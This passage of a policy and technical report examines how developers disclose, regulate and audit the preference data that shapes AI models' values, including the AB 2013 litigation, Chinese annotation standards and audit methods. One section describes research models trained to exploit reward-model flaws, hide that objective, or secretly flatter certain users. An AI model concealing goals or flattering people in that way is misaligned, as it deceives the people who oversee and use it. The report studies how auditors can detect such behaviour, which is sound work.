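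The hypothetical developer might not think of "prefer the answer a responsible professional would give" as a design choice, and so might omit it. It was one sentence in a set of guidelines, and whoever added it may have considered it obvious. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, so an engineer who noticed the omission could tell the authorities. This would be most useful if the engineer could also point them to the old guidelines.

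## What California, the US government and China require

California requires developers to publish a description of their training data. The US government asks vendors for little information about the data, but it puts conditions on the values of the language models it buys. China regulates both the data and the values, with rules for how annotators work and a list of what the data must not contain.

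### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 covers almost anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites before each release or substantial update. The duty also applies to systems released since 2022. The law exempts only systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that small companies and developers of open-weight models must also comply.

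The summary has to address twelve topics. Eight cover matters such as copyright, personal information, and the size and age of the datasets. The other four can apply to data that shapes a model's values. The table below compares some short answers the invented developer could give with those in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all the company's systems in about 270 words.

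| Topic | A short answer for the invented assistant | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the data furthers the system's purpose | "Comparisons teach the assistant to give helpful answers" | Data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Types of labels | "Preferred and rejected" | None |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "We filtered the data to improve safety" | "A variety of techniques" improve performance and accuracy |
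| Whether the developer used synthetic data | "Yes" | Yes |

A preference comparison is useless without its label, but the topic on labels requires the developer to describe only the types of labels, such as "preferred". The developer can keep private the standard that contractors applied when they preferred one answer to another.

California's topic on data cleaning goes further than the European template, which has no place to report the filter that deleted 400 of the invented comparisons. The developer would have to disclose that it had cleaned the data and explain why. It could truthfully write "We filtered the data to improve safety", but that would not tell readers that the filter had favoured therapy answers.

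AI feedback does not fit the law's definition of synthetic data well. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) gives the statute's text, which says synthetic data generation uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Answers written by a model probably qualify. A judgment that one answer is better than another doesn't resemble any seed data, so a developer could plausibly not disclose its AI judge. The hypothetical developer would still have to answer "yes" because models wrote its answers, but this would not reveal that a model also judged 40,000 pairs of them.

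The statute is clearer about fine-tuning. Its definition of training expressly includes fine-tuning, and a company that substantially modifies somebody else's model for public use also counts as a developer. An update is substantial if it materially changes how the system works or performs, including through fine-tuning. If the invented developer retrained its assistant to remove the therapy habit, it would probably have to ensure its summary was up to date before releasing the new version. A summary as general as OpenAI's might not need any changes.

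AB 2013 may have a loophole for reward models. One part of the law refers to data used to "train" the system, and another to datasets used in its "development". The invented developer used its 100,000 comparisons to train a reward model, which is never released to the public, and then used the reward model to train the assistant. The comparisons clearly contributed to the assistant's development, but lawyers could argue about whether they were used to "train" it, and no court has settled the question.

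### What Anthropic and xAI disclosed

Anthropic's California filing is more structured than OpenAI's, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). But PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both filings as broad and generalised, with no details of individual datasets that the companies consider sensitive.

In a separate notice on how it trains models, Anthropic says that human reviewers evaluate several answers to a prompt by criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. This confirms that people judge some of the answers, which was unclear from the company's European summary. Anthropic doesn't explain in the notice what reviewers should do when the safer answer is less helpful.

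xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, put its disclosure in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, where few people would think to look for it. The disclosure names broad groups of data, such as public internet data and material from third parties. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company calls it a limited disclosure made "as a precaution", and worries that California will find it insufficient.

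xAI has since published a European summary for Grok 4.5 as well. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, notes that it reports using all six of the template's categories of data. That includes "other sources", but a tick there need not mean that people judged the model's answers.

It is hard to tell whether any of the three California filings is good enough. Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) warns that the law does not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. The law also sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law, and that California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

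### xAI's case against California

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law takes its property, forces it to speak, and is too vague to obey.

The property in question is trade secrets, which xAI says include the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. A trade secret is valuable only while competitors don't know it, so xAI argues that a law forcing a company to publish one destroys it. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and AB 2013 offers none.

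xAI also has a fallback in case the courts treat the law as an ordinary regulation that merely reduces the value of property. It began building models in the spring of 2023, months before anyone introduced the bill, and expected existing law to protect its secrets. AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

xAI gives legal data as an example of why sources matter. Most developers would think of using state and federal court websites, but some might also use less obvious sites such as Justia. A rival that learned about the extra source could get the same data.

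That example is about pre-training, where the secret is mostly which sources to use. xAI's argument about data cleaning is more relevant to values. The company says its cleaning methods show which data it believes improves its models most. A filter on preference data would likewise show what a developer wants its model to become.

The free-speech argument starts from the principle that the First Amendment protects a choice not to speak, even when the speech would be purely factual. xAI relies heavily on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about a California law that made social-media companies report on their content-moderation policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which a law passes only if it is closely tailored to a compelling interest.

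xAI also accuses California of trying to influence what its models say. A legislative analysis of AB 2013 suggested that disclosure would help people "identify and mitigate biases". xAI fears that developers would drop datasets that the state might consider biased, so a law about inputs would end up changing the views that models express in their outputs. It argues that consumers would learn more from tests of the finished model, such as the checks for political bias that it already publishes.

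Finally, xAI complains that it can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages. The topic on purpose might require it to reveal how much it values each dataset, or it might be enough to say that the data makes its models better. (OpenAI evidently took the second view.)

California responds to the free-speech argument that the summaries are factual information about a product. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta called them "classic commercial speech", which gets less protection than political speech. The state's lawyers add that the information helps people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. On trade secrets, they say the law requires only high-level descriptions and xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

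Several AI researchers and two organisations supported the state on appeal. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports their view that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. They are right about values, because tests of the invented assistant would easily reveal that it recommends therapists too often but could not show whether a contractor, a filter or an AI judge was responsible. But none of the California filings published so far would show that either.

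### The March ruling and the November hearing

Federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.

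Bernal found nothing in the statute suggesting that California wanted to change models' output. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but it came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and no legislator had said it. He accepted that some people might avoid a model because they thought its training data was politically biased, and he thought they were entitled to do so.

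The judge was also unpersuaded by xAI's argument that the law is vague. The law follows the words "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and xAI used the word "dataset", which it called unclear, throughout its own complaint. But he put off deciding how "training" data differs from "development" data until he had more evidence of how legislators and the industry use the terms.

The ruling was a fairly narrow win for the state. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of winning its free-speech claim, and that further evidence might show that high-level summaries have little use for consumers. But Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) also quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

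xAI appealed. Its opening brief, filed in May, called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. In its September reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. By then it had already published the European summary for Grok 4.5. That summary names its sources mostly by category, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory, but xAI evidently thinks that some account of its data is safe to publish.

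The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the twelve topics are only a minimum and the statute does not say what else a summary might need. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. A decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, because Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over. Developers have to keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

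California's two main defences are in tension. Vaguer summaries are less of a threat to trade secrets, but they make it harder to argue that consumers benefit. OpenAI's 270-word summary threatens trade secrets about as little as a filing could, and it makes the benefit to consumers about as hard to defend.

A law requiring developers to publish their annotation guidelines would be far more useful for understanding a model's values, but it would probably face a harder constitutional challenge. Guidelines that tell contractors which answers are hateful or one-sided resemble a content-moderation policy much more than a list of ingredients does, so *X Corp.* would be a closer precedent. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, legislators would have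 more freedom to require such details.

The decision could also affect laws that aren't about training data. In a Tech Policy Press article, supporters of AB 2013 warn that a win for xAI would become a "roadmap" for challenging California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws mainly require the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Neither requires developers to describe their preference data or who judged it, though a developer might choose to mention such data when explaining how it makes a model safe.

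### What vendors must tell the US government

The federal rules concern values directly. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order criticizes models that put diversity ahead of accuracy, including one that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as Vikings when asked for pictures of them.

The US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first requires models to be truthful and admit uncertainty, and the second requires them to be politically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can therefore sell a model with some built-in ideology if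 the vendor is open about it.

The order lets vendors provide this openness by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every conversation), specification, evaluations or other relevant documents. Training data is not on the list, and the order also discourages agencies from demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data.

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order in a memorandum called *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. An agency must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. If the agency needs more, it can ask about the vendor's pre-training, post-training and bias tests.

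A vendor can thus meet the minimum with a model card that summarises the training process. It doesn't have to supply a data card, the comparisons or the instructions the judges followed. An agency could learn much more by asking about post-training, if its staff knew which questions to ask. Sensible first questions would cover guideline versions, dropped annotators and the AI judge's prompt.

The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap. If the invented developer had told its contractors to prefer answers that favour one party's tax policy, it would have intentionally encoded a partisan judgement. But if it gave no such instruction and happened to hire 200 contractors who nearly all voted the same way, the assistant could pick up their politics without anyone intending it. Ali and colleagues found that training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' changed how their models behaved.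 A developer that never recorded who its judges were could truthfully say that it had not intentionally encoded anything.

New federal contracts must require vendors to comply with the rules, and a vendor that doesn't fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. This gives companies that want federal business a good reason to check their models for political bias.

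Critics can reasonably ask whether the government's idea of neutrality is neutral, since the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and no comparable dogma from the right. The usual defence is that the government is acting as a customer, and can refuse to buy a model without stopping the company from selling it to everyone else. That defence is weaker if developers train one model for all their customers, because the largest buyer's preferences could then shape the version the public uses.

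### China's rules for annotators

China regulates the people who label data as well as the companies that use it. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination when they select training data, and work to make that data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

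Article 8 requires a developer to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, train its annotators, and check samples of their work. Under Article 19, regulators inspecting a developer can require it to explain its annotation rules and the sources, scale and types of its training data, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. For the invented assistant, an inspector could ask about the instruction "prefer the answer a responsible professional would give". California's twelve topics and the European Union's Annex XI do not mention such instructions.

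Three Chinese national standards, in force since 1 November 2025, add technical detail. GB/T 45652-2025 covers the security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning, GB/T 45674-2025 covers annotation, and GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for the whole service. The standards are recommended rather than compulsory (the "T" marks this), but ignoring them is risky because a developer has to go through a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a public chatbot.

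The third standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 with unusually concrete rules for annotators. Developers must train and test annotators and let only those who pass do the work. They must also retrain them periodically and suspend or disqualify them where necessary. The same person can't both annotate and review within one task, and each annotator must have enough time to do the job properly.

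TC260-003 also separates two kinds of annotation. Functional annotation teaches a model to do its tasks well, and people must check a sample from every batch. If they find inaccurate labels, the annotators redo the batch. If they find illegal or harmful content, the developer must discard the batch. Safety annotation teaches a model to avoid prohibited content, and at least one reviewer must approve every item.

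To show that it had followed these rules, a developer would need records of who labelled each batch, who reviewed it, which rules applied to it and what training the annotators had received. Most voluntary documentation published in Europe and America includes nothing comparable. But China does not require developers to publish any of this, so an outside researcher may know no more about the annotators behind a Chinese model than about those behind an American one.

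### Pass rates for values

The sampling tests are the first part of the Chinese system that assesses the values in the data. Under TC260-003, a developer must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The developer must then test the complete training data in two ways. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% must pass. Software that uses keywords or classification models checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

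An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Some, such as discrimination by ethnicity or sex, violations of privacy, and the promotion of terrorism, would worry regulators almost anywhere. Others are listed to protect the Chinese state, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image.

If the invented developer tested its 100,000 comparisons separately from its other data, people would check 4,000 of them and could find problems in no more than 160 for the data to pass. Software would have to check at least 10,000 and could reject no more than 200 of those. These look like demanding tests of preference data.

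However, the human sample comes from all the training data, and pre-training documents vastly outnumber preference comparisons. If the developer also had a billion web documents, a random sample of 4,000 items would contain an average of 0.4 comparisons. The reviewers would usually see none of the data that taught the assistant how to treat grieving people, and would have to rely on the separate checks of each annotated batch.

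Those checks would probably miss the therapy habit too. Recommending a therapist isn't one of the 31 risks, and a reviewer who compared the labels with the contractors' instructions would find no mismatch. The tests can detect values that the authorities already prohibit, but they are poorly suited to finding an unwanted value that nobody thought to list.

TC260-003 also contains tests of the finished model. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so developers can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive. This gives them an incentive to train the model on approved answers to political questions as well as to delete forbidden answers.

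The case for regulating data in this way is partly practical. A filter on a chatbot's outputs can miss something the model learned from its training data, because the model may repeat it in a form the filter doesn't recognise. Checking annotators' work before training also catches mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Companies can plan for a specific standard, such as 96% of 4,000 items, much more easily than for a term like "high-level".

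But the exact percentage can make a political judgement look like a measurement. Two reviewers could disagree about whether an article on a failed government policy damages the country's image, so the pass rate depends on who reviews it. A developer with a deadline has a strong incentive to delete borderline items, since a model is unlikely to repeat criticism it has never seen. The measures also require objective and diverse training data, and it is hard to see how a developer could fully meet that requirement on political subjects while removing everything that might fail.

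## Checking that the record is true and complete

A false record can look exactly like a true one, so an auditor needs evidence from people and systems that had no part in writing it. Much of that evidence already exists for other reasons. Vendors, for instance, keep careful count of the judgements they supply so that they can be paid for them.

### Reconciling the documents

Reconciliation means comparing the record with other evidence and explaining every difference. For the reward model in the invented case, an auditor might find this:

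| Developer's record | Other evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors judged 60,000 comparisons | The vendor invoiced for 66,000 | 6,000 |
| The AI judge decided 40,000 | The company hosting the judge billed for 40,600 | 600 |
| Training drew 106,000 examples | The computing log shows 212 steps of 500 examples | None |
| Training used two files | The storage log shows that the job opened three | One file |

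Filtering and deduplication removed 600 comparisons about grief and loneliness, which accounts for the 600 missing AI verdicts. The developer says the other 6,000 were practice judgements from the contractors' first weeks, which it never used. The computing log supports this, since 212 steps are too few to have included them. If the log had shown 224 steps, the run would have used 6,000 more examples than the record lists, most likely the practice judgements. The third file may just hold comparisons for testing the reward model, but the auditor should open it to check.

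If someone replaced 500 comparisons with 500 different ones, every total in the table would stay the same. The auditor therefore also recomputes the hash of each stored file and compares it with the one in the training manifest.

Next, the auditor traces individual items in both directions. Starting from a row in the training file, the auditor looks for the original judgement in the vendor's system, the payment for it, and the guidelines in force on the day of the judgement. This tests whether the record is true but not whether it is complete, because a sample drawn from the record can't include a row that the record omits. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with judgements in the vendor's system and look for each one in either the training file or the log of deletions.

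If 1% of the 60,000 human judgements are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the only false judgements are 300 that one contractor made up, the chance falls to 78%, so it is better to check a few judgements from every contractor.

The auditor also has to notice when a sampled row is false. If a contractor let a chatbot choose between answers, the records still look normal. The auditor might notice that the contractor spent only four seconds on each pair of long answers, or almost always agreed with one particular chatbot.

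*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends interviewing staff to learn how a company makes decisions in practice, rather than how its policies describe them. The engineer who launched the training run may remember that it crashed and restarted with a different file, and the vendor's manager may remember an instruction that arrived by chat. It makes sense to ask them before showing them the written record, because seeing it could easily influence what they remember.

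Data that the developer used but never listed is the hardest to find. The auditor can search the company's accounts for payments to data suppliers that the record doesn't mention and to AI companies whose models it doesn't name. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing public documents with private ones, protecting whistleblowers, and accounting for how the company used its computing power. Computing records should reveal a large secret training run, but a short run on a few thousand comparisons would be easy to miss.

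### What each kind of access allows

Few outsiders get to see invoices and storage logs. What they can check depends on what the developer lets them see:

| Access | What an auditor could learn about the therapy habit | What would remain unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer says it used human and AI feedback | Whether that is true |
| Querying the model | How often the assistant recommends a therapist, and to whom | Where the habit came from |
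| Inspecting the data | Therapy won 60% of the AI-judged comparisons about grief and loneliness | Whether training used this data, and how often |
| Inspecting the training code and logs | The filter's rule and the fourfold weight | Whether contractors really made the judgements |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to query the model. The same data can produce very different models, depending on the code and settings, so only the finished model provides direct evidence of how it behaves. This is a good argument when an auditor wants to know what a model does, but queries are close to useless for checking whether 200 people judged its training data.

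Access to the training procedure can reveal choices that are not obvious from the data or the model. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed counted an emoji reaction as five likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor could read thousands of posts without discovering that weight, but would easily see it in the formula. The same is true of the fourfold weight on conversations about grief and loneliness.

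### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their flaws, and then trained it to conceal this objective. The training data included synthetic documents about those flaws. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model.

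*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes much of their success to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without access to the data failed.

This is encouraging evidence for letting auditors see the data, but it comes from only one model, and the losing team also lacked access to the model's weights. The data was also unusually revealing, because some of the documents described the flaws in plain English. No row in the invented developer's data contains the words "recommend therapists whenever possible", so an auditor would have to notice a pattern across hundreds of comparisons.

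Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test in which the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no access to the training data. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and had the investigator look for these behaviours. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, even though it could make ten guesses each time. With the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58% of runs.

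Tools for reading the models' internal workings helped less. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better.

The queries sometimes revealed something about the training data. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like the ones in its training data. This way, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model, but it rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat.

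### Committing to data before training

A developer can make cheating harder by committing to its data before training starts. It hashes every row, combines the results into one short hash, and gives that to an auditor. If users complain about the therapy habit a year later, the developer can't quietly replace the comparisons about grief, because the new rows wouldn't match the old hash.

The hash doesn't have to reveal anything about the data if the developer adds random characters to each row before hashing it. Without them, someone who already had a prompt and its two answers could hash the row with each possible verdict and see which hash matched.

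The weakness is that a developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check this, which they call proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes each piece of data and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
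2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints along the way, and gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints.
3. The auditor recalculates the seed. Changing one character of the data would give a completely different order, so the developer can't invent a more respectable dataset afterwards to fit the same checkpoints.
4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just learned from the data that supposedly came before it.
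5. The auditor re-runs any suspicious stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

The fourth step works because models briefly remember recent data unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this using the model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts a text:

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

Suppose the average loss on unseen texts stays at 3.2. Before the model trains on a particular forum post, its loss on the post is also 3.2, so memorisation is zero. Just afterwards, the loss falls to 3.0 and memorisation jumps to 0.2, then gradually fades. If many texts show no jump at the reported point, the developer probably didn't train on them then. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any parts of the training the auditor re-runs.

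In experiments on a small GPT-2 model, the method detected checkpoints spliced together from two training runs, fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones, and runs that had skipped some of their reported training data.

Secret additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't test a model's memory of texts that nobody has disclosed. Re-running one stretch of training did reveal an addition of 5% undeclared computer code, but the auditor has to pick the right stretch. A large addition makes the weights move suspiciously far, so the auditor knows where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection.

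That is a serious gap for data that shapes a model's values, because altering even a small share of the comparisons can give a model a new quirk, as the experiment with Olmo showed.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the answers the model learns from don't exist yet when the developer has to commit. The invented developer might be able to adapt it for the reward model, whose 100,000 comparisons exist in advance, but not for the assistant's training on the reward model's scores.

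### Newer methods and their costs

Re-running honest training usually doesn't give exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Auditors therefore can't expose tiny additions to the data by requiring an exact match. They have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer can hide small changes among them.

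In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this by fixing the order of every calculation. They work at Gensyn, which makes software for reproducible training. Anyone can re-run a step of their model's pre-training on an ordinary computer and get the same result, down to the last bit. Re-running everything is too much for one person, so the team wants many volunteers to check a step each. Training this way costs about five times as much as training with standard optimised software.

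*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The developer seals a record of every step before the auditor chooses which steps to re-run. For models with 7 billion parameters, this made training 13.4% to 49.9% slower, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor needs the same type of chip as the developer and has to see the data.

If k of a run's N steps are false and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is:

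P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. If an auditor picks 10 steps at random from a run of 200, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are. The real chance can be somewhat higher, because re-running a step also means re-running the steps between it and the last checkpoint.

The hypothetical reward model trained for 212 steps of 500 examples each, so a developer could hide 500 undisclosed comparisons in a single step and probably not be caught. The auditor would have to check about 190 steps to have a 90% chance of including that one. But training on 106,000 comparisons takes little compute compared with pre-training, so it may make sense to re-run the whole job.

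Xia and colleagues also tried using warning signs, such as unusually large changes to the weights, to decide which steps to check. This cut audit time by 49% or 67% when the cheat involved changing the learning rate, a setting that controls how much the model changes at each step. But when the cheat involved skipping updates, the audit took 38% longer than with random checks.

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. This is still far too slow for whole training runs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image-recognition network. At that speed, the invented reward model's 212 steps would take 53 hours to prove, and each training step of a language model would probably take much longer.

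One method takes 131 seconds for the main operations in a 13-billion-parameter model, but it proves only how the finished model scores on a test the auditor chooses. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a compromise that ties a model to its claimed dataset without proving every step.

Another option is secure hardware, which protects a calculation from the computer's owner. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer hands over hashes during training, and the customer later has selected parts of the training re-run on such hardware. This takes less computation than a full proof, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes compromise AI workloads running on secure hardware.

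Even a perfect proof would cover only the computation. It could show that step 90 used a particular comparison, but not that a person had judged it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers using verified training records to show that a developer trained a model to follow a particular constitution, and concludes that how to do this is still an open problem. For now, an auditor needs invoices and interviews to check whether the contractors did their jobs.

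### Testing from outside

Someone with no inside access can try membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. The tester checks whether the model predicts the item unusually well. In the strongest versions, the tester also trains many similar models, some with the item and some without it, to measure how much difference it makes.

Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether they could tell which items were in the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their tests worked to some extent, but in practical settings they scored below 0.7 on AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training item above a random item from outside the training data. Guessing would score 0.5, and a test that scores 0.7 ranks three pairs in ten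 the wrong way round.

The mistakes also follow a pattern. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. If an auditor used such a test in court, the developer could discredit the auditor by showing how often it failed on similar items. This would be a problem in the therapy case, because messages from grieving people often resemble one another.

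To convincingly accuse a developer of training a model on a particular item, an auditor has to know how often the test gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure this rate for a large model. Measuring it would require equivalent models trained without the item, but outsiders don't know exactly what else was in the training data and can't afford to retrain the model.

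They recommend sounder tests, such as planting "canaries" in the data beforehand. Suppose a vendor writes 1,000 equally strange sentences, picks one at random and hides it in a batch. A model that wasn't trained on the batch would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting the hidden sentence better than the other 999. An auditor could use canaries to check whether a developer really discarded a batch, but would have to arrange this with the vendor before delivery.

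Preference data is an especially poor target for any of these tests. In the invented case it trained only the reward model, which the public can't query. (A developer that trains its assistant directly on stored pairs is easier to test.)

### Secrecy and levels of assurance

The best checks require access to the data, code and weights that companies most want to keep secret, for much the same reasons xAI gave in its lawsuit against California. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. In a merger, a "clean team" can study confidential files in an isolated "clean room", and its members stay out of any decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work under similar rules, on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, with contracts that make them liable for leaks.

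*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running training in a data centre that both sides trust. Software can also help protect both sides' secrets during tests of a model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

A much simpler check could be enough for the hypothetical developer. An auditor could visit its office, match the vendor's invoices to the rows stored there, and leave with only the totals and a list of discrepancies.

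How much a clean audit means depends on how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Access to training information | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements about its training | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Samples of training logs and parts of the data | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples and secret training runs |
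| 3, high | All the data, detailed logs and cryptographic records of training | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

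A level 1 audit would hardly test the record, since the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it trained the model. Reconciliation could begin at level 2, but only if the auditor chooses the samples. If the company chose them, it could hand over the 98,000 ordinary comparisons and leave out the 2,000 about grief and loneliness. Even when the auditor chooses, level 2 assumes that the company isn't actively trying to deceive anyone, so an auditor would need level 3 to say with much confidence that the record was complete.

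The levels cover safety and security in general, so an auditor could spend the whole budget on cyberattacks and biological weapons without opening the preference data. Anyone who wants that data checked should make it a requirement in the contract. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits.

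They also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. If the invented developer wouldn't let anyone see the vendor's invoices, the audit report should state that nobody has verified the 60,000 human judgements because the developer chose not to allow it.

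## Auditing which values the data contains

After an auditor confirms that 200 contractors and an AI judge made the invented developer's 100,000 comparisons, somebody still has to read the comparisons to learn what they reward. Several research groups have tried this on HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic published from its early helpful and harmless assistant.

### Counting values with Value Imprint

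In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) set out to count how often different human values appear in training data. To build a list of values, they first searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value". They narrowed 2,361 results to 120 articles, assigned each article one main value, and grouped similar values into seven categories.

Five researchers then labelled 6,501 entries from HH-RLHF with the value that seemed dominant in each. An entry is a whole conversation, ending in one of the two answers that a worker compared. As a check, all five labelled the same 200 entries, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

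Finally, they trained a small language model to imitate the labels and ran it on three datasets: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and the Alpaca GPT-4 demonstrations. People who checked 500 of the model's labels agreed with 84% of them.

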